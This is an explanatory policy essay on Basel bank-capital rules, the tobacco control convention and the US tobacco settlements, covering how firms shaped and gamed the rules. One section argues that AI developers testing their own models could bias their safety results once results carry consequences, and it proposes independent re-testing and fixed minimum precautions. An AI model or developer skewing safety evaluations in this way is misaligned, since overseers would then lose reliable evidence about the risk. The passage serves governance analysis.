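Central bankers from a group of rich countries founded the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed and left foreign banks with unpaid trades. The committee now has members from 28 jurisdictions. Its standards have no legal force of their own, so supervisors can revise them without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty, but every standard then has to go through national rule-making.

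In the United States, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation turn the Basel standards into binding rules. They publish a proposal, invite comments and vote on a final rule. In the European Union, the Parliament and the member governments pass legislation, and in Britain a part of the Bank of England writes the rules. At each of these stages, banks can ask for changes they did not get in Basel.

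Regulators wanted a common standard for much the same reason as nuclear suppliers wanted common safeguards. A bank that holds less capital can lend more cheaply, so if one country tightens its rules alone, its banks may lose business to foreign ones. In the 1980s American and British regulators worried particularly about Japanese competitors. The Basel Committee agreed on its first capital standard, later known as Basel I, in 1988.

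### How the capital ratio works

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, mainly money from shareholders and profits the bank has kept. It is not cash set aside. A bank that lends 100 might fund the loan with 8 of capital and 92 of deposits and other borrowing. If the borrower repays only 95, the owners lose 5 and the depositors lose nothing. If the borrower repays only 90, the loss exceeds the capital and the bank cannot repay everyone.

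Basel I required capital of at least 8 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets:

capital ÷ Σ wᵢLᵢ ≥ 0.08,

where L is the size of each loan and w is its risk weight. A loan of 100 with a weight of 100 per cent counts in full and needs 8 of capital. With a weight of 35 per cent, the same loan counts as 35 and needs only 2.8. A bank with 8 of capital can therefore lend 100 at the higher weight or about 286 at the lower one.

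Banks usually want to hold less capital than regulators would like, since deposit insurance and the hope of a bailout keep their borrowing cheap. Under Basel I they had few ways to argue about the risk weights, because the committee had fixed them for broad categories. But the categories were so crude that nearly every company loan had a weight of 100 per cent. Lending to a strong company therefore took as much capital as lending to a weak one that paid more interest.

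### Letting banks set their own weights

The committee's answer was Basel II, published in 2004, which allowed a large bank to replace the fixed weights with an "internal ratings-based" approach if its supervisor approved. For each borrower the bank estimates the probability of default within a year (PD). In the advanced version it also estimates the share of the loan it would lose in a default (LGD) and the amount the borrower would owe at that point. The committee's formula for company loans then gives the capital needed for each unit lent:

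K = LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD] × m

Φ is the normal distribution, R measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move together, and m adjusts for the length of the loan. The formula converts the default rate the bank expects in an ordinary year into the rate for a year so bad that it comes once in a thousand. The bank must hold enough capital to cover the extra losses in that year.

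Suppose a bank lends 100 for two and a half years to a company with a 0.38 per cent chance of default, and would lose 45 per cent of the loan in a default. In the very bad year, the chance of default rises to about 8.3 per cent. The extra loss comes to about 3.6, and the adjustment for the loan's length raises the capital requirement to 4.9. If the bank instead reports a 0.28 per cent chance of default, it needs only 4.2 in capital.

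Lowering a borrower's estimated probability of default by a given amount saves more capital when the borrower already looks safe. On a loan of 100, lowering the estimate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent saves about 1.8 of capital. Lowering it from 0.25 per cent to 0.1 per cent saves about 1.6, though the reduction is less than a third as large.

A bank that underestimates its risks can report a ratio above 8 per cent without holding the capital the committee intended. It still complies with the rule if it uses an approved model. Supervisors can reject a model, but many banks have more than a hundred models, with thousands of parameters in total.

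### Evidence from German loans

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, checked banks' estimates of default probabilities in Germany, which introduced Basel II in 2007. They used the central bank's records of individual loans and the reform's gradual introduction. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some portfolios under the new approach and others still under the old one. The bank estimated default probabilities for both, but those for portfolios still under the old approach had no effect on its capital requirement.

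A company may borrow from two large banks, only one of which has moved its company loans to the new approach. Both banks estimate the chance that the company will default in the coming year, but a low estimate reduces the capital required only at the bank that has moved. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that did not, which reduced capital requirements by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

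The interest rates that banks charged suggest that they knew the risks. Rates on loans under the new approach were similar to or higher than those on loans still waiting to move to it, and losses were also similar or higher. Underreporting was worst where banks gained most from it: on loans to safe-looking companies, at banks short of capital, and at banks with much of their balance sheet in loans. The advanced version of the approach, which leaves more to the bank's judgement, produced larger errors than the simpler one.

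The problem was mainly in new lending. In 2009, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. The banks don't seem to have rewritten old estimates, since a company's estimate barely changed when its existing loan moved to the new approach. Behn and colleagues compare the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

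They also calculate that the capital required for the loans under the new approach would have been €34.7 billion (76 per cent) higher if the banks had used actual default rates. This figure is rougher than the comparison within companies, because it also includes honest mistakes and the effects of a recession. But bad luck is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the errors persisted every year until the data ended in 2012, through a downturn and a recovery, and the same banks did not underestimate the risk of their waiting loans in the same way.

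Only the largest German banks could justify the cost of the new systems, and they increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to banks that kept the fixed approach. The study covers only Germany and does not compare the value of the extra lending with the added risk of bank failure. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the three economists nevertheless conclude that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability.

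### The same loans, different answers

In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 large international banks to assess the same hypothetical loans to governments, banks and big companies. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were. If every bank had started with a capital ratio of 10 per cent, the differences in their estimates could have moved a bank's reported ratio as low as 8 per cent or as high as 12, though most banks would have stayed between 9 and 11.

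This exercise is weaker evidence of manipulation than the German study. Governments and large companies rarely default, so there is little data, and careful analysts can reach different figures. The committee also found that about three quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights came from real differences in what they owned. Still, an outsider comparing two published ratios could not tell how much of the difference came from the models.

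In December 2017 the committee added an "output floor" to Basel III, the standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis, to limit how far banks' own models could lower their required capital. Once the floor is fully in force, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5 per cent of the total under the standard weights. If the standard weights give 1,000 and the bank's models give 600, the bank must use 725. Under an 8 per cent rule its required capital rises from 48 to 58. The bank still has a reason to report low risks, but only until its total reaches the floor.

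### Did the banks capture the committee?

Ranjit Lall, a political scientist, argued in a 2012 article that Basel II served large international banks because they reached the drafters first. The banks' lobbying group, the Institute of International Finance, had close contacts with the committee and pressed early to let banks use their own models. By the time smaller banks and regulators from developing countries understood what was at stake, the committee had made the main choices. The German results fit this account, since the largest banks gained and smaller competitors lost ground.

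Kevin Young, another political scientist, reached a more cautious conclusion about the same negotiations in an article published that year. Young found that banks had plenty of access to the committee but that their lobbying often failed to change the text. For instance, the most advanced banks wanted to use full models of how risks combine across a whole portfolio, but the committee refused. It also introduced a capital charge for operational risk, such as fraud and computer failures, over the industry's objections.

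Banks lost arguments about particular capital charges but won the right to supply the numbers used to calculate their largest one. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if that right was worth more to banks than the arguments they lost. They may not have needed much pressure to win it, because regulators also disliked the crude Basel I categories and the banks already had the data and models to replace them. That advantage resembles the "technological power" that Falkner found among CFC producers.

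### Adopting a standard and keeping to it

When the committee reviews its members' rules, it grades them as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. Most members have done well in these reviews, with the large exception of the European Union. In December 2014, the committee graded the EU's version of Basel III materially non-compliant overall and the United States' version largely compliant.

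The European rules matched the Basel standard on most of the 14 points the committee examined. But they exempted banks from a capital charge on many derivatives with companies, pension funds and governments. (Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on interest rates, currencies or other prices.) They also made the internal ratings approach more generous, partly through a discount for loans to small businesses. The committee could publish its grade but could not impose a penalty, and the EU later kept both the exemption and the discount.

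Even a good grade is weak evidence of effectiveness, because it mostly reflects how closely a country's rules match the text of the standard. A country can copy the standard word for word and still have banks that underestimate their risks, as German banks did. The weights can also leave out a risk entirely. Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to American technology companies, failed in March 2023 with capital ratios above the minimum. Much of its money was in government-backed bonds, which carry low weights because default is unlikely, but rising interest rates had cut their market value.

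### The last part of Basel III in the United States

The committee wanted its members to apply the 2017 changes from January 2022, then gave them another year because of the pandemic. American regulators published their first proposal in July 2023. They estimated that it would raise requirements for common equity, the capital that takes losses first, by 16 per cent at the bank holding companies it covered.

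Large banks lobbied hard against the rule, as the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (证券时报) reported in *美联储重大宣布，华尔街迎“利好”* (2026). Their trade associations bought television advertisements warning that it would make mortgages and business loans more expensive. They also argued that it would push lending towards private funds outside the rules. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, outlined a softer version, but it never reached a vote. After Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Barr's role went to Michelle Bowman, who had voted against the 2023 proposal.

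The regulators started again in March 2026. The table shows their estimates beside the two earlier ones. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) gives the earlier estimates. The 2026 figures come from a Fed staff memo reported by ABA Banking Journal (2026), a publication of the American Bankers Association.

| Plan | Banks in the estimate | Change in required common equity |
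|---|---|---|
| Proposal, July 2023 | Bank holding companies covered by the rule | +16% |
| Outline, September 2024 | The largest, globally important banks | +9% |
| Proposals, March 2026 | Largest banks | −4.8% |
| Proposals, March 2026 | Midsize banks | −5.2% |
| Proposals, March 2026 | Smaller banks | −7.8% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because they cover different groups of banks. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, the 4.8 per cent cut, worth about $42.1 billion, also includes the effect of changes to stress tests and to a separate limit on borrowing, so it overstates the change in the Basel rule alone. Individual banks also differ widely from the average. Debevoise (2026), an American law firm, notes that the estimated changes for the nine largest holding companies have a standard deviation of 8.7 per cent, so a few of them may well face an increase.

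The new plan would require less capital overall but make the measurement of it harder to manipulate. Banks with at least $700 billion in assets would use one set of calculations instead of two, with standardised methods for credit and operational risk, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). This would largely remove the kind of estimate that went wrong in Germany. Certain midsize banks would also have to count gains and losses on some of their bonds before selling them, which addresses part of the problem at Silicon Valley Bank.

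Barr cast the only vote against the proposals on the Fed's seven-member board. The regulators argue in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) that capital would still be well above its level before the 2008 crisis. That is a fair point, and it means Basel III has had a lasting effect even where its last part has stalled. Fitch, a credit rating agency, accepts that capital is unlikely to fall sharply soon but warns that several small relaxations could together wear down the banks' buffers, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*.

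On 1 December 2026 Bowman told Congress that the Fed should finish the rules that month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). The board then scheduled a vote on the final version for 10 December, according to the investment newsletter *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026). The proposed timetable would phase in the changes for the largest banks over five years. American banks still did not have to follow the last part of the standard nine years after the committee agreed it.

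The banks' campaign, together with doubts among some of the Fed's own governors and in Congress, probably explains why the planned increase fell from 16 to 9 per cent. A change of government cannot explain that reduction, because the regulators who had proposed the increase were still in charge. The move from an increase to a cut came only after the election, and the new officials might have made it without any lobbying. But the campaign had helped to delay a final rule until they arrived, and an industry that expects a friendlier government can gain a great deal from such a delay.

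### Waiting for the Americans

The American delay led Europe to delay too. The EU applied most of the final Basel III package from January 2025 but postponed the new rules on banks' trading, first to January 2026 and then to January 2027. European officials did not want their banks to face higher costs than American competitors in the same markets. Britain moved its start date several times. In January 2025 the Bank of England chose January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans, and it later proposed delaying the trading rules on internal models by another year.

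Nuclear suppliers also feared being undercut, but their seven governments could make a deal in secret and apply it immediately. The Basel members each had to turn their agreement into law at a different time, and a government that moved first risked the others not following. The committee's reviews could identify late adopters but could not compensate banks in countries that had kept to the timetable.

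### When AI developers measure their own risks

AI companies are in a position similar to that of banks under Basel II when they design safety tests, run them on their own models and decide what the results mean. The German study suggests that the risk of biased results would grow if a binding accord attached serious consequences to them. A test may give unbiased results when a company uses it only for its own information, as the banks' estimates for their waiting portfolios did, but become less reliable once a bad result delays a product. Researchers could bias the results without fraud through their choices of which tests to run, how hard to push the model and when to stop looking, much as banks could choose among defensible models.

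Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) includes a case study of the Basel Committee and other financial bodies as a source of lessons for AI. The company proposes that national and international rules build on standards that industry, academics and civil society help develop. Basel II shows both the appeal and the risk of relying on industry's methods, because the banks knew more about measuring credit risk than their supervisors did and used that knowledge to hold less capital.

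Some of the remedies used in banking could also work for AI. Several laboratories could test the same AI model to see how far their results differ, just as 32 banks assessed the same loans. Evaluators with no stake in a release could repeat a developer's tests, providing a comparison like the one the German researchers drew from loan portfolios still waiting to move to banks' internal risk models. An accord could also set minimum precautions that apply whatever the test results, just as the output floor limits how much a bank can gain from a favourable risk model. A threshold based on computing power resembles the fixed risk weights of Basel I in that it is fairly hard to manipulate but a poor guide to how dangerous a particular AI model is.

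Checking predictions against events would be much harder for AI than for banking. Thousands of companies default on their loans, so a researcher can eventually discover that a bank's estimates of default risk were too low. If a developer claims that its model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, there may never be evidence against the claim, or the only evidence may be a single catastrophe. The closest parallel in banking is lending to governments and large companies, where defaults are rare and banks disagreed about the risk even without obvious bad faith.

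### The six features in the banking industry

1. Concentration: high among international banks and low in banking as a whole. Nine holding companies make up the top two American regulatory categories, but thousands of smaller banks also lend and lobby.
2. Gain from the rule: small for most banks, though common standards protect them from foreign rivals with less capital. Basel II was an exception for large banks, which could use it to lower their requirements.
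3. Substitute: available at a price. A bank can fund its loans with more capital and less borrowing, or move into assets with lower weights. Under Basel II it could also lower its estimates, which was often cheaper.
4. Visibility of breaches: poor. Anyone can read a bank's published ratio, but errors in the estimates behind it may not show until borrowers default.
5. Control of outside supply: partial. The main financial centres all belong to the committee, but they apply its standards at different times, and lenders that are not banks fall outside them.
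6. Power of the home regulator: strong in law, since supervisors can reject a model or stop a bank from paying dividends. Their willingness to use it has changed with elections and with what other countries do.

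## Cigarette makers and the tobacco control convention

Cigarette makers' main product causes harm when used as intended, so a treaty against smoking succeeds only if people buy fewer cigarettes. A bank can hold more capital and go on lending, and DuPont could replace CFCs with another refrigerant, but cigarette makers had no comparable way to adapt.

Tobacco kills about 7 million people a year. Health advocates had discussed a treaty since at least 1979, according to Reuters' *Inside Philip Morris’ campaign to subvert the global anti-smoking treaty* (2017). Negotiations began after Gro Harlem Brundtland became head of the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1998. Company documents made public through that year's American tobacco settlement showed that executives had lied for years about the dangers of smoking. Governments adopted the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in May 2003,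 and it took effect in February 2005. By March 2026 it had 183 parties, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation* (2026). The United States signed the convention but has not ratified it.

### Firm duties and optional ones

The convention's text, published by WHO (2003), uses "shall" for some measures and "should", "may" or "as appropriate" for others.

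| Measure | What a party must do | What the text leaves open | Whom national law then binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking bans | Protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places | Other public places | Employers and owners of premises |
| Health warnings | Within three years, require warnings on at least 30% of a pack's main display areas | Warnings on 50% or more, and pictures | Manufacturers and importers |
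| Advertising | Within five years, ban all advertising, promotion and sponsorship, or restrict them if its constitution rules out a ban | How far the restrictions go | Manufacturers, media and event organisers |
| Taxes | Report its tax rates and trends in consumption | Whether to raise taxes, and by how much | Manufacturers and importers, who can pass the cost on to smokers |

The wording is therefore weakest on taxes, which researchers generally consider the most effective measure. WHO recommends that taxes make up at least 75 per cent of the retail price. If the manufacturer and the shop together keep 2 dollars a pack, the pack costs 4 dollars when tax is half the retail price and 8 dollars when it is three quarters. Reaching WHO's benchmark can thus mean doubling the price, and governments would not give up control over such a large decision.

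The convention sets no penalty for governments that miss a deadline. Parties report on their own progress, and arbitration is compulsory only for those that have agreed to it in advance. After two years as a member, a party can leave on a year's notice.

### Why the convention keeps the industry at a distance

Article 5.3 requires parties to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". The WHO FCTC's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* describe the conflict between the industry and public health as "fundamental and irreconcilable". They advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public where possible. They also advise governments to refuse voluntary agreements and draft legislation offered by the industry, and to keep its employees off advisory committees and treaty delegations.

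In other regimes, industry specialists sat on the ozone treaty's expert panels, chemical makers helped design weapons inspections, and banks supplied the risk estimates for their own capital requirements. Tobacco companies lost any similar role largely because of their record. A WHO expert committee studied the industry's internal documents and concluded that companies had deliberately undermined governments and WHO for years. In a 1989 document quoted by Reuters, Philip Morris considered how to "contain/neutralize/re-orient" the organisation.

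Governments also needed less help from companies than they had with CFCs, because a finance ministry can raise a cigarette tax without knowing how cigarettes are made. Officials do need information from manufacturers about ingredients and emissions, and the convention requires governments to make companies disclose it. Excluding AI developers in the same way would hamper regulators more, because developers know so much that governments do not.

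The rule itself has weaknesses. The guidelines are only advice, and Article 5.3 ends with the words "in accordance with national law". According to Reuters, the industry's supporters argue that this wording permits any lobbying that is legal in a given country.

### Did the convention reduce smoking?

*Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention* (Gravely, Giovino and colleagues, 2017) covers 126 countries over the convention's first decade. It examines five measures, which are taxes, smoking bans, warnings, advertising bans and help with quitting, and counts how many each country had at the highest level WHO recognises. It then compares the change in this count between 2007 and 2014 with the change in smoking between 2005 and 2015.

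The average share of people who smoked fell from 24.7 to 22.2 per cent. Each additional measure was associated with a further fall of 1.57 percentage points, or 0.94 after adjusting for region, income and membership of the convention (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 1.76). This doesn't prove that the measures caused the fall, since governments may adopt them when the public is already turning against smoking. Three of the seven researchers also worked for WHO while preparing the study.

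Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, tested whether cigarette consumption fell faster after the convention was adopted in 2003 than earlier trends would have predicted. Their data went back to 1970 and covered 71 countries, which account for more than 95 per cent of the world's consumption. Consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, and the decline did not speed up significantly after 2003. The result was the same when they used 1999, when negotiations began, or the year the convention became binding on each country.

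They also predicted consumption from each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development. By 2008 the average adult worldwide was smoking 150 more cigarettes a year than predicted, well within the model's margin of error. But by 2013 adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while those in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more.

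Both studies can be right, because a measure can work where governments adopt it and still be too rare to change the global trend. By 2014, 51 of the 126 countries had none of the five measures at the highest level, and only one had all five. The figures from Gravely and colleagues also allow a rough estimate of the effect of joining the convention. Between 2007 and 2014, the parties gained about 0.8 of a measure on average, and the ten non-parties gained 0.4. If membership caused the whole difference and each measure cut smoking by 0.94 percentage points, joining lowered smoking by about 0.4 points. Ten countries are a poor comparison group, but an effect of roughly that size would be hard to see in global consumption.

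Hoffman and colleagues suggest that companies may also have responded to strict rules in rich countries by moving their marketing and lobbying to poorer ones. Such leakage would mean that comparisons between countries overstate the global benefit. The study did not test this idea, and rising incomes could also explain why people in poorer countries smoked more than predicted.

A later study, *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024), is more favourable to the convention. It examined smoking among people under 25 in 170 countries, excluding China. Ten years after ratification, there were 24 million fewer young smokers than expected from earlier trends, a reduction of 15.5 per cent. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 0.4 million to 47.6 million. The share of young people who smoked fell about 22 per cent below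 the earlier trend in countries that had also raised tobacco taxes substantially, and about 7 per cent below it in the others.

This study does not settle the matter, because its results were nearly the reverse of what Hoffman and colleagues had found. The largest improvements were in low-income countries, and progress in rich countries was slower than before. Part of the difference may be that Paraje and colleagues studied young smokers instead of total cigarette consumption. Their method may matter too, since they chose the best-fitting of five models for each group of countries, and projecting a curved trend ten years ahead can greatly magnify a small error.

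The evidence that the convention changed laws is stronger than the evidence that it changed smoking worldwide. *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures* (Hiilamo and Glantz, 2021) found that the time since a country ratified the convention was associated with its adoption of smoking bans and picture warnings, even though the convention makes the pictures optional.

*A cross-national analysis of demographic variation in daily smoking across 22 countries* cites figures showing that the share of people who smoke fell from 27.8 to 19.6 per cent between 1990 and 2019, but population growth raised the number of smokers from 0.99 billion to 1.14 billion. Reuters reported in 2017 that global cigarette sales had fallen by only 1.9 per cent since the convention took effect, and that an index of tobacco shares had more than doubled in a decade, largely because companies raised prices.

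### Philip Morris at the treaty meetings

The same investigation drew on thousands of pages of internal documents, dated 2009 to 2016, from Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Philip Morris International Collection* now includes documents that Reuters acquired.

When the parties to the convention met in Moscow in 2014, Philip Morris had a 33-person team working on the conference. An early draft decision included a request that governments support excluding tobacco from trade agreements, which companies had used to challenge packaging laws. The final version contained only a reminder that governments could consider health when negotiating such agreements. The executive leading the team called this "a tremendous outcome". The parties also delayed measures on companies' legal liability, but adopted guidelines with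 a recommended minimum tax of 70 per cent, which Philip Morris had opposed.

At the next meeting, near New Delhi in 2016, a Reuters reporter saw a senior Vietnamese delegate get into a van carrying a Philip Morris executive. The company confirmed it had met Vietnamese delegates and said it had complied with Vietnam's laws. In Moscow the Vietnamese delegation had often taken the same positions as Philip Morris. Influencing one delegation can be enough, because the parties traditionally decide by consensus.

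Philip Morris also wanted more delegates from outside health ministries. The number of delegates linked to interests such as tax, finance and agriculture rose from a few dozen in 2006 to more than 100, according to *Documents reveal Philip Morris' campaign to subvert the world's anti-smoking treaty* (Kalra, Bansal and colleagues, 2017). The company had 600 corporate affairs executives, while the convention's secretariat had 19 staff.

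The documents are better evidence of what the company tried to do than of what it achieved. Lobbyists writing to colleagues have a reason to claim credit, and a Thai official who chaired a committee in Moscow told Reuters that delegates genuinely disagreed. The company also failed to stop a strict tobacco law in Uganda.

Companies can also work through front groups, which promote a company's interests while appearing independent, and such links are often hard to prove. In a 2015 planning document, Philip Morris discussed arranging protests by farmers before the meeting in India. Farmers did protest outside WHO's offices in New Delhi, but Reuters could not determine whether the company was behind the protests.

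### Lawsuits that failed and still caused delay

In 2010 Philip Morris brought a claim against Uruguay under the country's investment treaty with Switzerland. Uruguay had required warnings on 80 per cent of the front and back of each pack and allowed only one variant of each brand. The company wanted Uruguay to repeal both rules and pay about $25 million, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2016). IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016) reports that the tribunal dismissed all the claims in July 2016 and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal expenses. This covered about 70 per cent of Uruguay's costs, leaving the country to pay roughly $3 million.

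Philip Morris also challenged Australia's 2011 rules against logos and distinctive colours on cigarette packs. Its lawsuit and its investment claim both failed. Five governments complained to the World Trade Organization, which eventually ruled in Australia's favour.

New Zealand had planned similar packaging rules, but in 2013 its government postponed them to see how Australia's cases turned out. As of 2017, they were due to start in 2018. A former Philip Morris employee told Reuters that the company used trade treaties "to scare governments away from doing regulatory changes". Since each year of delay protects sales, a lawsuit can be worth bringing even if the company expects to lose. Large American banks also gained from delay when the last part of Basel III stalled.

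### Interference scores and the 2025 conference

*Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) scores 100 countries on how well their governments resist the industry, with lower scores better. Brunei did best with 14, and the Dominican Republic did worst with 98. Of the 90 countries with earlier scores, 46 did worse than before and 34 did better.

Campaigners compile the index, and groups in each country score their own government from public information. Standards may therefore differ between countries, and a secretive government may score better because less evidence against it is public. The scores can also reflect policies that campaigners dislike. New Zealand fell from 2nd place to 53rd partly because it repealed a law meant to create a smoke-free generation, according to RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'* (2025). A new government might repeal such a law without any pressure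 from the industry.

Some of the index's cases are more convincing than its scores. In Slovenia, an anti-corruption commission released documents showing that members of parliament had copied lobbyists' text into a bill to delay standard packaging by three years. Malaysia's deputy health minister admitted that the industry had successfully lobbied against a ban on selling tobacco to anyone born from 2007 onwards.

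In November 2025, 160 parties met in Geneva for the convention's eleventh conference. They adopted decisions on liability, the environment and funding for national programmes, according to PAHO's *Global tobacco control conference concludes with decisions on environment, liability* (2025). The decisions on liability and the environment only invited governments to consider further action. A proposed ban on plastic cigarette filters failed, according to Sassmannshausen's *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products* (2025). The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which Sassmannshausen calls industry-aligned, held a rival conference in the city.

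The hardest dispute concerned e-cigarettes and heated tobacco. Manufacturers present these products as less harmful replacements for cigarettes, while many health campaigners say companies use them to addict young people to nicotine. Brazil proposed encouraging further measures against nicotine addiction, and Saint Kitts and Nevis offered a text closer to the industry's position. The parties could not reach consensus and postponed the issue until 2027. Campaigners blamed industry interference, but governments also disagree about these products for their own reasons, and under the consensus rule any disagreement can block a decision.

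### When the state owns the cigarette maker

China has about a third of the world's smokers, and state-owned companies sell most of its tobacco. The State Tobacco Monopoly Administration, which regulates the industry, and China National Tobacco Corporation, which makes the cigarettes, are in effect one organisation. Paraje and colleagues report that the smoking rate among people under 25 rose from 10.7 per cent when China ratified the convention to 13.1 per cent ten years later. They attribute this partly to the state companies' interest in keeping up sales, and partly to the wide range of cigarette prices, which lets smokers switch to cheaper brands.

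All governments collect tobacco taxes, but a government that owns a cigarette company also depends on its profits. It can weaken a tax increase by having the company absorb the increase, so that smokers pay the same price and have no new reason to quit. The treasury then gains in tax roughly what it loses in profit.

Under the guidelines on Article 5.3, governments should treat state-owned tobacco companies like any others, keep them off treaty delegations, and separate tobacco policy from the management of the industry. The guidelines cannot remove a government's financial interest in a company it owns. China ranks 79th in Assunta's index and shares with the Philippines the worst score for industry involvement in policy.

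State ownership does not always lead to weak policy, though. Thailand also has a state-owned cigarette maker but ranks 24th, while the United States and Switzerland, where private companies make cigarettes, rank close to the bottom. China alone cannot explain the lack of a global acceleration, because Hoffman and colleagues got the same result when they left it out.

### The six features in the tobacco industry

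1. Concentration: high. Four multinational companies and the Chinese monopoly dominate the business, although farmers and shopkeepers can add many voices to a campaign.
2. Gain from the rule: very little. Companies protected their profits by raising prices, but they did not need a treaty to do that.
3. Substitute: partial and disputed. E-cigarettes and heated tobacco give companies something else to sell, but governments disagree about whether to encourage, restrict or ban them.
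4. Visibility of breaches: good for taxes, packaging and most advertising, which anyone can check. It is poor for private meetings between companies and officials.
5. Control of outside supply: partial. A government can apply its rules to every legal cigarette sold in its territory, wherever the factory is, but smuggling remains a problem and only 71 parties have joined a separate protocol against it. Companies can also market harder in countries with weaker rules.
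6. Power of the home regulator: strong in law but often unused. It matters less here than in the other cases, because the countries where people buy cigarettes can act without the countries where the companies are based. Philip Morris International runs its operations from Switzerland, which has not ratified the convention, yet Uruguay could still regulate its packs.

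## Agreements signed by the companies themselves: tobacco settlements in the United States and Europe

The largest American cigarette makers agreed by contract to limit their marketing almost five years before governments adopted the tobacco control convention. Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard signed the *Master Settlement Agreement* in November 1998 with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled separately. In 2004 Philip Morris International signed a contract with the European Union to curb cigarette smuggling, and three other makers later signed similar ones. Lawsuits led to both the American and the European agreements.

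### What each side gave up in 1998

The four companies agreed not to target anyone under 18 and to stop using cartoons such as Camel's mascot, Joe Camel. They had 150 days to take down their billboards and their advertisements on public transport. With a few exceptions, they could no longer sponsor concerts or team sports under a brand name. They also closed their lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute, and promised not to oppose certain state laws meant to keep cigarettes away from young people. They could still fight tax increases and advertise inside shops.

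The companies' annual payments started at a base of $4.5 billion in 2000 and reached $9 billion in 2018, and they have no end date. Each of the four companies pays according to its share of their combined shipments. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement* explains that the payments rise by at least 3 per cent a year for inflation and fall when the companies sell fewer cigarettes. Because a company that sells more pays more, the charge works much like a national cigarette tax.

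The settlement also gives states an interest in continued smoking. At a 1999 North Dakota Legislature hearing, Heidi Heitkamp agreed that payments would fall to zero if Americans stopped buying cigarettes. States can spend the money as they like. Alabama received $91.8 million in 2025, but the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids puts its state spending on tobacco prevention at $1.8 million.

In return, the states dropped their lawsuits and gave up civil claims over the companies' past conduct, including for harm that had not yet appeared. They also gave up future claims for money arising from the ordinary use of cigarettes, such as the cost of treating smokers. Individual smokers could still sue over their own injuries. No court had yet ruled on the states' allegations. In 2006 a federal court found similar allegations proven against several of the same companies, according to the New Mexico Attorney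 General's *Complaint Motion to Enforce MSA* (2022). The states might have won more at trial, but a result would have taken years.

Any state can ask its own courts to order a company to comply, and a company that ignores the order risks fines or criminal sanctions. For the first seven years, attorneys general could also inspect a company's records and interview its staff if they had reason to suspect a breach.

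### How outsiders undercut the signatories

The signatories had to recover their payments from smokers, while manufacturers outside the agreement had no such cost and could charge less. The table uses market shares from *Cigarette Prices, Promotions, and Market Share*.

| Company | Share of US market, 1997 (%) | Share of US market, 2003 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris | 48.1 | 45.8 |
| R.J. Reynolds | 24.2 | 19.8 |
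| Brown & Williamson | 15.9 | 9.8 |
| Lorillard | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Total | 96.9 | 83.9 |

The four companies lost 13 points of market share in six years. An independent auditor calculated that about 8 points had moved from signatories of all sizes to manufacturers that had not signed, according to Tobacco Law Blog's *Arbitration Panel Rules Against State of New Mexico* (2013). The other 5 points probably went mostly to smaller manufacturers that had joined the agreement, as more than fifty did after 1998.

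The negotiators had foreseen the problem and let the signatories pay less if they lost ground to outsiders. The formula ignores the first two points of lost share:

loss = (S₁₉₉₇ − 2) − S

reduction in payments = 3 × loss,

where S is the signatories' combined market share in the year before the payment, and S₁₉₉₇ is the same companies' share in 1997. If outsiders gain 8 points, the loss counts as 6 and payments fall by 18 per cent. (Above a loss of 16⅔ points, the reduction grows more slowly.) The reduction applies only if a firm of economists finds that the settlement was a significant factor in the loss.

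A state could protect its payments by passing and "diligently" enforcing a law that removed the outsiders' cost advantage. States that had not done so then absorbed its share of the reduction. Suppose ten states each expect 100 and the formula takes 180 from the total. If none has enforced its law, each loses 18. If eight have, the other two lose 90 each. A state that neglected its law could therefore lose far more than the signatories had lost to outsiders in that state.

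### Escrow laws and their loophole

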